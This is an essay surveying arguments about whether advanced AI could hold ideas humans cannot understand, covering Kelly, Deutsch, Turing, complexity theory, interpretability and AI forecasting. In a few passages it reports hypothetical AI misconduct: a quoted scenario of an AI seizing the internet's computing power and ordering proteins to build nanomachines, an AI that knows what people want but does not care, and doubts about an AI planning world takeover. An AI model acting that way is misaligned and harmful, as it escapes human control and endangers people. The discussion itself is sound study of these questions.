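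Anyone can apply this rule to a person, a stock market or a neural network without knowing whether it is conscious. "This system predicts better than any human in these twelve fields" is then a clear claim that can be true or false. Steering is harder to score because two equally skilled generals can fight for opposite outcomes, but once the goal is known, people can check how often a system reaches it.

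This answers the objection that superintelligence is a meaningless idea. It doesn't show that a superintelligence would have ideas people couldn't follow, because a system could get a high score by thinking in familiar or unfamiliar ways. If anything, its predictions should become less strange as it improves. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that minds with the same information tend to make the same predictions as they get better, because there is only one reality to predict. A superhuman weather forecaster would still forecast rain or sunshine. Any strangeness would be in how it reached the forecast, or in what a system did to reach its goal.

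Rao does describe one way to build a machine that would meet his conditions, which is to give it a particular place in the world and a body that it tries to protect. He thinks a child develops a self by learning to separate its own body from everything else, and that GPT-3, a language model trained on internet text, had no comparable world to learn from. He thinks producing a dangerous "super" mind this way is about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real. Steven Byrnes replies in the LessWrong discussion that if powerful AI turns out to need a robot body, people can give it one and sooner or later will. If Byrnes is right, we could use Rao's argument to identify what kind of machine to watch for, but it would give us little reason to think nobody will build one.

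### One scale or many

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objects to the idea of intelligence as a ladder, with mice near the bottom, humans higher up and machines climbing past them. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla. Nobody has a scientific way to do this. A squirrel can remember where it left thousands of acorns, which no human could do, but it does badly at most other things. Kelly concludes that intelligence is a bundle of many abilities and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

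Yudkowsky and Soares accept that intelligence isn't a single quantity. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, from If Anyone Builds It, opens with "No". But one system can still rank above another without a single scale. If it is better at every ability, it comes out ahead however anyone weights them. The weights matter only when each system is better at some abilities, and even then, one side's advantages may be the ones that matter. Chimpanzees climb better than people, but people decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, also from If Anyone Builds It, notes that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in the past thirty years and chimpanzees have won none.

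A better reason to be careful with the single scale is that it may not suit AI systems. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists summarise as one general factor. A comment in *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, on LessWrong, suggests that this happens largely because human brains all have roughly the same design. AI systems with different designs need not show the same pattern, so a forecaster can't assume that a system far ahead in mathematics will also be far ahead in persuasion. The commenter thinks that arguments for rapid self-improvement are only slightly weaker if intelligence is a bundle of abilities.

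Kelly also argues that no mind can be good at everything, because every design involves trade-offs. A Swiss army knife does many jobs, but none of them very well. He wrote this in 2017, when most leading AI systems did one job each, and the argument looks weaker now that a single language model can write software, translate poetry and prove theorems. A general mind can also get round the trade-off by making specialised tools. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that people have built machines that fly faster than a falcon and dive deeper than a sperm whale.

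Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) revive Kelly's point in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, arguing that humans are not truly general and that AI should specialise. But the "superhuman adaptable intelligence" they propose is hardly less ambitious than general intelligence, since it could learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and also do things that people can't.

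Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who co-wrote that paper, explains in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) that people think they are general because they can handle the problems they can imagine and don't notice the many they can't. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that such arguments confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence. A mind can be very general without being able to solve every possible problem. Whoever is right about the word "general", LeCun's argument supports the people Rao criticises, because if there are problems humans can't imagine, a machine with different limits might solve some of them.

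Kelly expects machines to think in ways found nowhere in nature, just as aeroplanes fly with fixed wings and propellers, which no bird has. He argues that they must, because real machines have limited time and memory. With unlimited amounts of both, one computer could in theory imitate any other, but without them he thinks the kinds of thinking that are practical on silicon will differ from those that are practical in a brain. He calls AI "artificial aliens", and his list of possible future minds includes one that uses quantum computing and whose logic humans can't understand. His argument therefore gives little support to the view that advanced AI will be mundane. He rejects the idea of a single machine that surpasses us in everything, and instead expects hundreds of limited minds that differ from us and from each other.

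He also doubts that intelligence can go much beyond the human level, and asks why humans might not already be near the maximum. He argues that nothing in physics is infinite, so intelligence won't be either. That is reasonable, but a finite limit can still be far above human intelligence. Computer hardware sends signals millions of times faster than neurons do, so it would be surprising if human brains were at the limit for speed of thought.

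### Thinking without experiments

Kelly also criticizes what he calls "thinkism", the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. In *Thinkism*, Kelly (2008) imagines that a machine smarter than any human appears in February 2045, and says "not much" happens the next day. He quotes a much more dramatic scenario from an essay about the Singularity, in which the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and solves protein folding for artificial proteins in a few more. It then orders proteins by email from laboratories, and two days later it has the parts for a tiny machine that can build more advanced ones.

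Kelly objects that this confuses intelligence with work. Nobody can discover how cells age by reading every paper and thinking hard, because the necessary data isn't in the papers. Experiments on living things take days or years, since cells grow at their own pace. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. Simulations help less than people hope, because they run faster than reality only by leaving something out, and somebody then has to check whether the missing part mattered.

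*Think Twice* (2013), a blog post written in reply, points out that people have overlooked ideas for centuries while having everything they needed to discover them. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have made hot-air balloons, but the first recorded flight took place in 1783. Around 100 BC, Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, which used about thirty bronze gears to show the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets. More than 1,400 years passed before anyone made something as complex. A machine that read everything might find many such gaps. It might also run experiments in parallel, or choose them so well that ten would yield as much information as a thousand.

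The disagreement is about how much can be settled with existing data. If two theories fit every measurement so far, thought alone can't show which is true, and somebody has to make a new measurement. If only one theory fits and nobody has noticed it, a better thinker could find it without new data. Predicting how proteins fold needed both new measurements and better analysis. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of natural proteins very accurately, which human biologists had failed to do for decades, but it learned from an archive of shapes that laboratories had spent about fifty years measuring.

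Kelly's argument doesn't apply to mathematics, where proofs don't require physical experiments. It is also more about how fast discoveries come than how strange the ideas are, and Kelly expects a super AI to ask questions that no human would ask. The examples in *Think Twice* are better evidence for a mundane future, since a Roman who saw a hot-air balloon would have grasped the idea within minutes.

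### Neither a person nor a mere machine

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Rao that people misjudge AI by imagining a person, but add that people also misjudge it by imagining a "mere machine". They call the second mistake mechanomorphism, and reject arguments that make either mistake, even when they like the conclusion. For instance, they expect superintelligent AI to be extremely dangerous, but not because it will resent working without pay, since resentment is a human emotion that a machine may not have. They also don't expect it to kill everyone by blindly following an order, like a runaway lawnmower, without realising that people would object. A machine good enough at prediction would know what people wanted, but might not care. The film *The Matrix* makes both mistakes, because it assumes that machines would be cold and logical and would therefore feel disgust, a human emotion, at how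 emotional people are.

Their main example of mechanomorphism is Garry Kasparov. In 1989 he said that no machine would ever beat him, because machines lacked intuition and imagination. In the first game of his 1996 match against Deep Blue, the computer gave up a pawn for no immediate gain. Kasparov was stunned, called it "a wonderful and extremely human move" and felt he had met a new kind of intelligence. He won that match by giving the computer nothing definite to calculate towards, and decided that he had a few years left, but he lost the rematch the following year.

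Deep Blue found the pawn sacrifice by searching a vast number of positions and judging each one by a fairly simple method. Kasparov was right that it lacked a human feel for long-term structure, but wrong to think it would therefore play badly. If it searched far enough ahead, its calculations included the long-term consequences anyway.

Critics who say a machine can't have brilliant ideas because it lacks some human quality are repeating Kasparov's mistake. It is also a mistake to take a brilliant move as a sign of an unfathomable mind, since this one came from a dull procedure carried out on an enormous scale. Kasparov could even explain that the sacrifice worked because it broke up his pawns and exposed his king.

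Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the AI they worry about would work "in a new, weird way", but the two fallacies they describe don't establish this. Giving up the assumption that a machine thinks like a human doesn't justify assuming the opposite, and they say themselves that people have to look at how a system is made and how it behaves. Comparisons with humans can also be useful when they concern the right traits. Any capable agent might have reasons to plan ahead, whereas it would be a strange coincidence if an AI fell in love with a human. *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* notes that humans already have many of the properties that people fear in AI, such as pursuing goals persistently, deceiving others and being hard to predict.

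### A dilemma for both sides

The critics may be right that unimaginable minds are a projection, and AI may turn out to think much as people do. Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want, argue that this would bring little comfort. They pose a dilemma about AI that can do nearly everything humans can. Either it works internally as humans do, or it doesn't. Working as humans do means that its abilities come from the same sources as ours, most of which nobody understands yet, whether or not it gets angry or is slow at arithmetic.

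If advanced AI works like a human mind, it should be easy to improve, because software is free of many of the limits on people. A scientist's most productive habit of thought, which today may be lost when the scientist dies, could spread to ten thousand copies of the AI in an instant. As each copy worked, it could be shown the most relevant idea from any other mind. A mind that didn't age could learn from problems that take several human lifetimes to work through. Progress might then be very fast, even though every idea was of a kind that humans have.

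If an advanced AI doesn't work like a human mind, people will struggle to understand it. We usually understand others by finding something similar in ourselves. You know what a friend means to do with a coffee cup because you both use cups in much the same way. A concept in a very different mind might have no counterpart in ours, so we would know it only from watching how the system behaved. Knowledge gained that way tends to fail when the system faces new problems, which is when people would need it most.

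A real system could fall between these alternatives, resembling us in some respects and not in others. A strange mind also would not always be hard to deal with. A proof is valid or invalid whatever produced it, and a contract can constrain a party whose motives nobody understands, so results can be easier to understand than the minds that produce them. Still, calling unimaginable machine ideas a human projection doesn't settle how worried to be, because human-like AI could be too fast for people to follow and unfamiliar AI could be too strange.

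### What is left of the charge

The charge of projection is most useful as a demand for detail. Someone who says that an AI will be godlike should be able to name the tasks it would do better than people and explain how we could tell. Many forecasts pass this test. For example, "It will design better drugs than any company" is specific enough to be proved wrong, and it doesn't depend on consciousness or on a single scale of intelligence. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, Alexander (2023) argues that even claims about an intelligence explosion only need intelligence to exist in the fuzzy way that most concepts do.

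The charge of projection is also a reason not to extrapolate from abilities that people can measure to kinds of thought that nobody has described. A program that goes from beating amateurs to beating champions has become much better at its game, but that improvement does not by itself bring it closer to ideas that no champion could understand, and neither would more wins of the same kind.

The claim that humans couldn't understand some machine ideas is still meaningful. It would gain support if a machine made correct predictions using an idea that capable people couldn't use to make any correct predictions themselves, even with years of teaching and every available tool. Rao's argument gives no reason to rule this out, but the comparisons with ants and chimpanzees are weak evidence that it will happen.

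## The case that humans can understand anything a machine can

The comparisons with ants and chimpanzees depend on the assumption that some minds could understand things humans can't, just as humans understand things those animals can't. Defenders of the universality thesis agree that a chimpanzee can't learn what an electron is, but they say a person with enough time and the right tools could learn anything that any mind could. The thesis takes its name and much of its appeal from a discovery about computers.

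### Why a person can carry out any program

In the 1930s, a "computer" was a person who did calculations by following fixed rules. Many thousands of them worked in business, government and research, and the mathematician Alan Turing wanted an exact description of what such a worker could do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists what logicians require of the rules. They must consist of a finite number of exact instructions and produce the result in a finite number of steps. A person must be able to follow them using only paper and pencil and without insight or ingenuity.

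Turing's answer, in 1936, was an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, according to a finite table of rules. A very small table is enough to add one to a binary number. The machine starts at the right-hand digit. If the square holds a 1, the machine changes it to 0 and moves one square left. If the square holds a 0 or is blank, the machine writes 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), it changes the last two digits to 0 and the digit before them to 1, which leaves 1100 (twelve).

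A machine with this table can only add one. But Turing also described a universal machine, which keeps a description of another machine on its tape. At each step it looks up what the other machine would do, and does it. Modern computers work on the same principle, so one laptop can play chess and forecast the weather without anyone rebuilding it.

The Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out every rule-following method of this kind. The converse is easier to show. A program is a finite list of exact instructions, so a person with enough pencils, paper and time can work through any program, including those behind AI systems. A language model produces each word by multiplying and adding many numbers. Anyone who can do long multiplication could in principle do the same arithmetic and, given the same random numbers, get the same word.

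In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), the science-fiction writer says that his 1988 Amiga 500 could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that understanding works in a similar way. Aliens with a billion-year head start might think faster and know more facts, but they would use the same basic tools as we do. He thinks we could understand what they told us "given enough patience, and a very large notebook".

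Egan also thinks advanced ideas are less difficult than they look. He said in *Aurealis interview 2009* (Blackford, 2010) that scientists and mathematicians who work with them are mostly doing fairly simple things with ideas that other people happen not to know.

### Universal explainers

David Deutsch, the physicist who came up with the idea of a universal quantum computer (Barnum, 2012), argues in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can explain anything that has an explanation. According to a review on the website Fourmilab, they do this by making conjectures and criticising them, or by building whatever tools they need.

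Deutsch is concerned with good explanations, which account for what people observe and are hard to vary, according to *Book Review*, an online summary of his argument. The Greek myth of Persephone attributes winter to a goddess's yearly stay in the underworld. A storyteller could swap in another goddess or quarrel, and the myth would account for winter just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to vary, because the same tilt also determines the length of the days at each latitude and explains why the southern winter comes in June.

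This goes well beyond Turing. Following a program takes no insight, but explaining something new requires thinking of an idea nobody supplied and then finding what is wrong with it. Deutsch claims that this process can reach anything explicable. He also guesses that the ability arrives all at once, so a true AI would be a universal explainer like us, with no higher kind of mind to turn into. *Per reductionism, nothing should be fundamentally incomprehensible or fundamentally beyond reckoning* identifies general intelligence with the ability to keep adding new concepts to one's picture of the world and to use them fluently as they arrive. A calculator can't do this. Like Deutsch, the paper tentatively suggests that the ability may be all or nothing, by analogy with universal computers.

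Deutsch is responding to the astronomer Martin Rees, who speculated that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack only speed or memory, computers can supply more of both, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If they lack something that no amount of speed or memory could supply, then Rees's view amounts to saying that the world can't be explained, which Deutsch thinks is no better than believing in the supernatural.

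The second option overlooks a possibility. Machines could state, test and teach each other a lawful explanation that humans were unable to grasp. This would be cognitive closure in McGinn's sense, and nothing about it would be supernatural. To rule it out, Deutsch needs the claim that there is only one level of explainer. He tentatively accepts this claim because he knows of no plausible argument for further levels.

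Number systems show why the claim is hard to be sure of. With ten digits and a rule about position, people can write any whole number, but no finite string of those digits gives the square root of two exactly. Someone who had only ever met whole numbers might call the notation universal, and would have no way of noticing the omission. A system is universal for a particular range of tasks. Turing's work made that range precise for computers, but nobody has done the same for explanations.

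### The "no alien concepts" conjecture

The question has practical stakes for researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how the processes inside a neural network cause its outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that the field depends on an assumption much like Deutsch's.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi write C_M for the set of concepts a machine uses and C_H for the set a human interpreter understands. If everything in C_M is also in C_H, the human can follow the machine straight away. If not, the machine uses some concepts the human lacks. The human may be able to understand some of these with only effort or a good translation. They reserve the word "alien" for concepts that nobody can effectively translate into human terms.

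The "no alien concepts" conjecture is that AI systems based on neural networks have few or no concepts that are both vital to their behaviour and incomprehensible to humans. Ayonrinde and Jaburi develop this into what they call the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important to the machine's behaviour, and in its weak form they can understand most of it. The principle allows for humans having sufficient time, concise explanations, memory devices and other tools for thinking.

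Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that they give no argument that the principle is true. They argue instead that interpretability research can't succeed without it, which is a reason to hope that it is true but not evidence that it is. The principle also covers only machines within "some explanatory complexity class", a phrase modelled on the classes into which computer scientists sort problems, and nobody has yet defined such a class. Until someone does, a defender could dismiss any apparent counterexample by saying that the machine belongs to a different class.

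The weak form is easier to test, since researchers could measure how much of a model's behaviour their explanations account for. It is also less reassuring than it sounds, because engineers could understand 99% of the decisions made by a system that ran a power grid and still not understand the ones it would make in an emergency.

Understanding also comes in degrees. A rough explanation is enough to nudge a model's behaviour, but guaranteeing its safety requires a much more precise one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that people never interpret a network outright, only at a given scale of precision. Yampolskiy's demand for a 100% accurate explanation is the extreme case.

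### Following the steps without understanding them

Egan's notebook lets us run the aliens' thoughts, but it may not let us understand them. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book for answering Chinese messages. His replies convince people outside that they are writing to a Chinese speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word. A clerk can likewise follow the rules for turning 1011 into 1100 without knowing that the marks are numbers. Anyone who simulated a superintelligence by hand would be in the same position. Even if the simulation as a whole understood the alien physics, the person doing the calculations would not.

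In Egan's own example, an Amiga can run any program, given enough floppy disks, but it would be odd to conclude that an Amiga can understand anything. Very simple systems can be universal computers, perhaps including an ant's brain. If being a universal computer were enough for understanding, ants might be able to understand quantum theory.

Defenders usually reply that they mean universality in the software. Humans invented the idea of a universal machine and can teach it to each other, but nobody can teach it to an ant. This is a reasonable answer, but it rests on weaker evidence. Turing's result covers every possible program, whereas how much people have learned so far doesn't establish whether they can learn the rest. Deutsch never equates running a program with explaining it, so this doesn't refute his claim, but it does mean that Turing's mathematics can't be used to support it.

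The objection would be clearer if we could say what the man in the room lacks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) suggests in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that much of what we call knowledge is having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. Knowing Spanish or the rules of bridge is like this. Many people could quickly confirm that 43 × 37 is 1,591, for instance by working out 40² − 3². Far fewer could name the prime factors of 1,591, although the answer is the same fact. Many people have a fast method for multiplying but not for factoring.

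By this standard, someone who must rerun the whole simulation for every new question doesn't know what the simulated mind knows. A physicist who understands a theory can often say roughly what will happen before doing the calculation, and can tell when an answer looks wrong.

Some of Searle's critics argue that he makes his case look better by encouraging readers to picture a very crude program. As Aaronson explains, a program could in theory pass for human by looking up its replies in a table of every possible conversation, but the table wouldn't fit inside the observable universe. A program compact enough to exist would need to represent abstract concepts and reason with them. That may be a good reason to say there is understanding somewhere in the room, but it doesn't show that the man has any of it.

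### When "possible in principle" is worth nothing

The other objection is about resources. If a machine takes 10^15 steps to reach an answer, a person who did one step a second and never slept would need about 32 million years to repeat them.

Defenders can fairly say that this is what computers are for. If the only obstacle is the number of steps, more computers or more people can overcome it. A processor that does a billion steps a second would finish in about twelve days. Even without computers, the eight billion people on Earth could finish in a day and a half if the work could be split up perfectly.

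Computational complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, n. If the steps grow like n², a problem of size 100 takes 10,000 steps. If they grow like 2^n, it takes about 1.3 × 10^30, which would take a computer running a billion steps a second roughly 40 trillion years. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster could only solve a problem of size 110. Aaronson compares the gap between the two growth rates to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. He says that differences this vast have to count as differences in kind.

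Aaronson takes an example from a letter that the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956. Gödel asked how hard it is to find out whether a mathematical statement has a proof of n symbols or fewer. One method is to try every string of that length and check whether it is a valid proof. For n = 1,000, that means around 2^1000 strings, and the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before any computer finishes. Gödel wondered whether there might be a far faster method, a question computer scientists now call P versus NP. Aaronson reports that nearly all of them assume there isn't one, though nobody had proved this when he wrote.

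Aaronson's remarks on prime numbers bear even more directly on Egan's claim. The largest known prime in 2011 was 2^43,112,609 − 1. The next prime after it definitely exists, and a simple program is guaranteed to find it eventually, but nobody would call it a known prime. Aaronson suggests the difference is that we have a fast method for writing out the digits of the first number, but no method that we can prove to be fast for the second. Saying that humans "can" understand an idea because they would work it out in 10^30 years is like claiming to know the second prime.

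These limits apply to machines too. Problems that complexity theorists call intractable generally look at least as hard for people as for computers, and even a superintelligence could not try every string of 1,000 symbols with all the resources in the universe. Confirming that each line of a finished proof follows from earlier ones is also quick, even when the proof was hard to find. So people could check many results that they would never have found, although a reader who has confirmed every line may still not know why the theorem is true.

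The complexity objection therefore doesn't refute the original universality thesis, which assumes unlimited time, but it removes most of the reason to care about that version. To apply the thesis to life with advanced AI, its defenders have to argue that humans can understand anything a machine can within a limited time.

### Differences of quantity and differences of kind

One long online debate was about whether an AI could think a thought that no human could understand, even in a billion years. The person who started it argued that an average human mind is closer in kind to the best mind possible with limited resources than to a honeybee's. On this view, the only concepts we can't grasp are those too big to fit in working memory, and we can use a notebook or a laptop to hold what doesn't fit.

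The most common reply was that a large enough difference in quantity acts like a difference in kind. A medieval lord would be baffled by a stranger making gunpowder, even though the two have the same sort of brain and only a small gap in knowledge. Participants in related discussions were also sceptical about the notebook. People who solve a hard problem often start with a rough idea of the whole solution and fill in the steps later. A mind that can hold more steps at once may find solutions that nobody would find by leafing through pages, because the pieces have to be in one mind before the connection between them is visible.

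Somebody else asked at what IQ universality, the ability to understand anything, begins, and whether a person with an IQ of 70, 80 or 90 has it. Few people believe that every person, given eternal youth and a laptop, would invent quantum physics. If the ability comes in degrees, a machine may be able to have more of it than the cleverest human. A defender could say that the thesis is about learning ideas, not inventing them, and that average physicists did learn relativity from Einstein. But one can then ask at what IQ the ability to learn any idea begins.

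Another reply was that a chimpanzee comparing itself to an ant could have used the same argument to claim that it could understand anything, shortly before humans took over the world. Defenders can answer, as they would about Conitzer's ants, that an animal without language could not have made any argument.

The person who opened the debate conceded that a machine able to follow many lines of thought at once might have an enormous advantage. It could solve in a reasonable time problems that would take human scientists centuries. But they did not accept that it could solve problems humans would never solve. They also argued that complexity would limit machines too. Planning, for example, seems to involve searching through possible sequences of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length, so extra hardware might help a superintelligence much less than people expect.

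Other participants thought the question was fair but unimportant. They argued that if a machine does in a day what would take people longer than the age of the universe, people are left behind even if they could eventually have understood it. This is right about a contest that will be over by next year, but less convincing about science, where people have time to study what a machine has found and it matters a great deal whether they could ever understand it.

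### Short explanations, and what would count against the thesis

Understanding rarely requires repeating the machine's steps, which is the best answer to the complaint about resources. A record of an idealised pendulum's position, taken a hundred times a second for a year, would have more than three billion entries, but one equation and a starting position would reproduce all of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with this kind of compression. An explanation picks out regularities in the data, states them briefly, and lets people predict data they haven't seen.

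Aaronson gives the example of putting 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes, with no more than one in each. The programs that normally solve such puzzles try one arrangement after another, and the number of arrangements is a 1 followed by 3,003 zeros. A person sees at once that there is one pigeon too many. Researchers have proved that large classes of algorithms need exponential time to establish this. Aaronson doesn't think that only humans could ever spot such patterns. But the example shows that a fact with a hopelessly long derivation may also have a one-sentence explanation, so people might quickly understand something that a machine needed a long search to discover.

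There is some reason to expect that what an AI learns can be compressed. A system that does well on cases that weren't in its training data can't be relying on memorised answers. It must have learned regularities, which can be described more briefly than the cases they cover.

How far this helps depends on how short the explanation has to be. A network with a trillion numbers may greatly compress the data it learned from, but someone who read one number a second would take about 32,000 years to get through it, and there may be no way to shorten it much further. A shorter description also isn't always clearer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file doesn't obviously help anyone understand the original. The rules of chess take up a page or two and settle whether White can force a win, but a person can know the rules without knowing the answer.

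It is hard to say what evidence would refute the thesis. If people fail to understand a machine's idea, they may have been given a bad explanation. No general method can find the shortest description of a body of data, so people will seldom be able to show that no better explanation exists. A defender who allows unlimited time for understanding can also always reply that people need more time.

A version of the claim with a deadline could fail a test, though. Researchers might choose concepts that a system relies on heavily, give capable people five years to learn each one with the best lessons anyone could devise, and then test them on new cases. By Aaronson's standard, the learners would have understood a concept if they could answer much faster than by going through the machine's own steps.

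The researchers would have to decide beforehand which aids to allow. Aaronson asks why pencil and paper should be legitimate if a computer is not, and mentions work by Andrew Drucker that used a collection of stock photographs to extend people's memory for mental arithmetic. The Fourmilab review's list of tools includes scientific instruments, computers and perhaps our own far more intelligent descendants. If such descendants count as tools, the thesis can't be refuted, because anything that understands an idea on our behalf would count as our understanding it. A fair test would allow learners notebooks and ordinary software, but not the machine they were trying to understand.

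If they did no better than beginners on concept after concept, while the same teaching methods worked for other difficult subjects, that would be strong evidence against even the weak form of explanatory optimism. A less dramatic result would also count against it, such as the best explanations getting longer with each generation of machines until learning one took more than a working life.

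## The case that AI will be superhuman but uneven and built from familiar abilities

A forecaster can expect advanced AI to be fairly mundane without deciding whether the universality thesis is true. On this view, machines will do what people already do, such as reading, remembering, searching and guessing, but on a far larger scale and with more uneven skill.

Some people who hold this view say that a superintelligence would have familiar abilities and better equipment. Forecasters who predict minds of a new kind usually support the prediction by listing faster processing, larger memories and instant sharing of knowledge, which are all old abilities with better resources. A bolder version, which is harder to defend, claims that any mind has exactly eight ways to cope with limited information and conflicting demands, so a machine could only get better at those eight. But if the eight cover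 every possible intelligence, a frog presumably has them too and still cannot learn algebra, so two minds can share their basic operations and differ enormously in what they can understand.

### Speed, copies and reading

Speed is the easiest advantage to quantify. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, but one switch may do much less than one neural spike. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, therefore assumes that it takes a thousand sequential transistor operations to match a single spike. The machine would still think 10,000 times faster than a person, fitting about 27 years of thought into a day. This is an estimate of what the hardware permits once somebody has worked out which operations to run, not a measurement of any existing AI system.

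Costs matter as much as speed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold each year. Over ten years that is a factor of about a million, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $1,000. They call the result "cognitive industrialization", and it would happen even if AI gained no new abilities. Copying adds to the effect, because a company could give one AI system many lifetimes of simulated practice at a trade, run as many copies as it had customers for, and later pause them without losing anything. No firm can do that with human staff, but the copies would still be doing work that people recognise.

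Reading widely already seems to give AI an advantage. University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes a contest in which AI models judged new businesses better than people did, and adding a human lowered performance. Csaszar, the researcher, attributes the result to AI being less limited than people in time, memory and consistency, saying "No human has read as much as ChatGPT". An investor who had read as much and never got tired might have done just as well.

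### How a machine could improve on an expert

Kaj Sotala gives a more detailed account in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016). He starts from research on human experts, who seldom weigh every option. A firefighter who reaches a typical garage fire recognises it and knows at once what to do. If the situation is unfamiliar, she simulates it in her head, perhaps imagining a rescue harness fastened to a trapped person at various points and checking whether each would injure him. Sotala treats expertise as a combination of pattern recognition and mental simulation, and asks how far a machine could improve on each.

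The psychologist Gary Klein found that people's mental simulations are small, usually involving about three causes and six steps. One expert he studied, a professor, predicted how Poland would change from socialism to a market economy by thinking about inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. He expected unemployment to rise from under 1% to perhaps 10%. It rose more slowly because the government closed fewer factories than it had said it would. A larger simulation could have included the government's caution as a fourth cause. But the number of pairs of causes that might affect each other grows quickly, from three pairs with three causes to 435 with thirty. No one can track that many pairs mentally, while computer models already handle thousands of variables.

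Sotala adds that a machine would need better software, not just more memory chips, to gain this ability, because good working memory in people may depend partly on skill at ignoring irrelevant information.

A machine could also pay attention to several things at once. One forecaster had to judge whether scientists would find polonium in the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat's remains. He first checked whether anyone could detect it years after a death. Then he separately considered whether Israel had poisoned Arafat, whether Palestinian rivals had, and whether somebody had planted the polonium afterwards. A person must investigate these possibilities one at a time without forgetting the overall question. A machine could assign each to a separate process and use another to combine the findings. Teams of human forecasters already do something similar and outperform individuals, even though team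 members must read much of the same material and can share it only as fast as they write.

Sotala mentions a study of Facebook users in which men who "liked" a page called "Being Confused After Waking Up From Naps" were more likely to be heterosexual. No expert would have thought to look for this pattern, but anyone can understand it, so only the detail was surprising. Better pattern recognition might also lead to progress in subjects where human experts do badly. Weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed good theories.

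Sotala expects machines to represent the world in a roughly human-like way. He argues that human experts learn the smallest set of cues that tells them what to do, and that an efficient machine would learn the same set. But a short list of cues suits a mind with a small working memory. A machine with a much larger one could combine thousands of weak cues, and a human expert would hardly have chosen the Facebook page as a cue.

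### Where prediction stops

Critics of the idea of superintelligence, including Neil Lawrence, argue that the world limits what intelligence can achieve. Errors in measuring today's weather grow over the course of a forecast, and extra computing power can't replace the missing measurements. History may be even harder to predict. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how.

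Sotala accepts these limits. He thinks no machine could plan a world takeover that covered every contingency in advance. Chess experts can't plan a whole game from the first move either, but they beat beginners by responding better to each new position. An AI might likewise fail to foresee a terrorist attack but predict the government's response to it more accurately than anyone else.

He also doubts that people are close to the limits. In a large forecasting tournament, the best participants, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. Many superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on forecasting and had no special knowledge of the subjects.

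Ten years later, there are AI forecasters to compare with them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, these are usually general models such as ChatGPT or Claude, with an added program to guide them through the task. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), also on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander rates forecasters on a scale where an average human scores 0 and a perfect forecaster about 100. The best AI forecaster scores about 30, professional human forecasters 35, and the best human team between 40 and 50.

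Alexander thinks it 70% likely that AI will go far beyond the best humans. His three rough guesses at the highest score an AI could reach are 56, 65 and 85. He bases them on earlier advances in forecasting and on how far computers have overtaken people at chess. To illustrate the scores, he imagines that a prediction market run by top human forecasters gives a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen. On average, an AI scoring 56 would give the event a 54% chance, and one scoring 85 would give it 62%. That improvement would be worth a lot of money, but the forecasts would still be far from certain.

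These comparisons may make AI forecasters look better than they are. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* objects that the comparisons use professionals other than the company's certified Superforecasters, who work in teams, and that no leading AI lab has accepted the company's invitation to a proper contest.

### Strange intelligence

The forecasting scale measures one skill, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no such scale exists for intelligence as a whole. Like Kelly, they reject the idea that AI advances along a single line from narrow skills to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are countless goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them.

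When a machine and a person are good at different things, which of them is more intelligent depends on how much weight each ability gets. Suppose a machine scores 95 at proving theorems and 40 at making sense of a cluttered room, while a person scores 50 and 90. The person has the higher average, 70 to 67.5, if the two tasks count equally, but the machine leads by about 77 to 63 if theorems count double.

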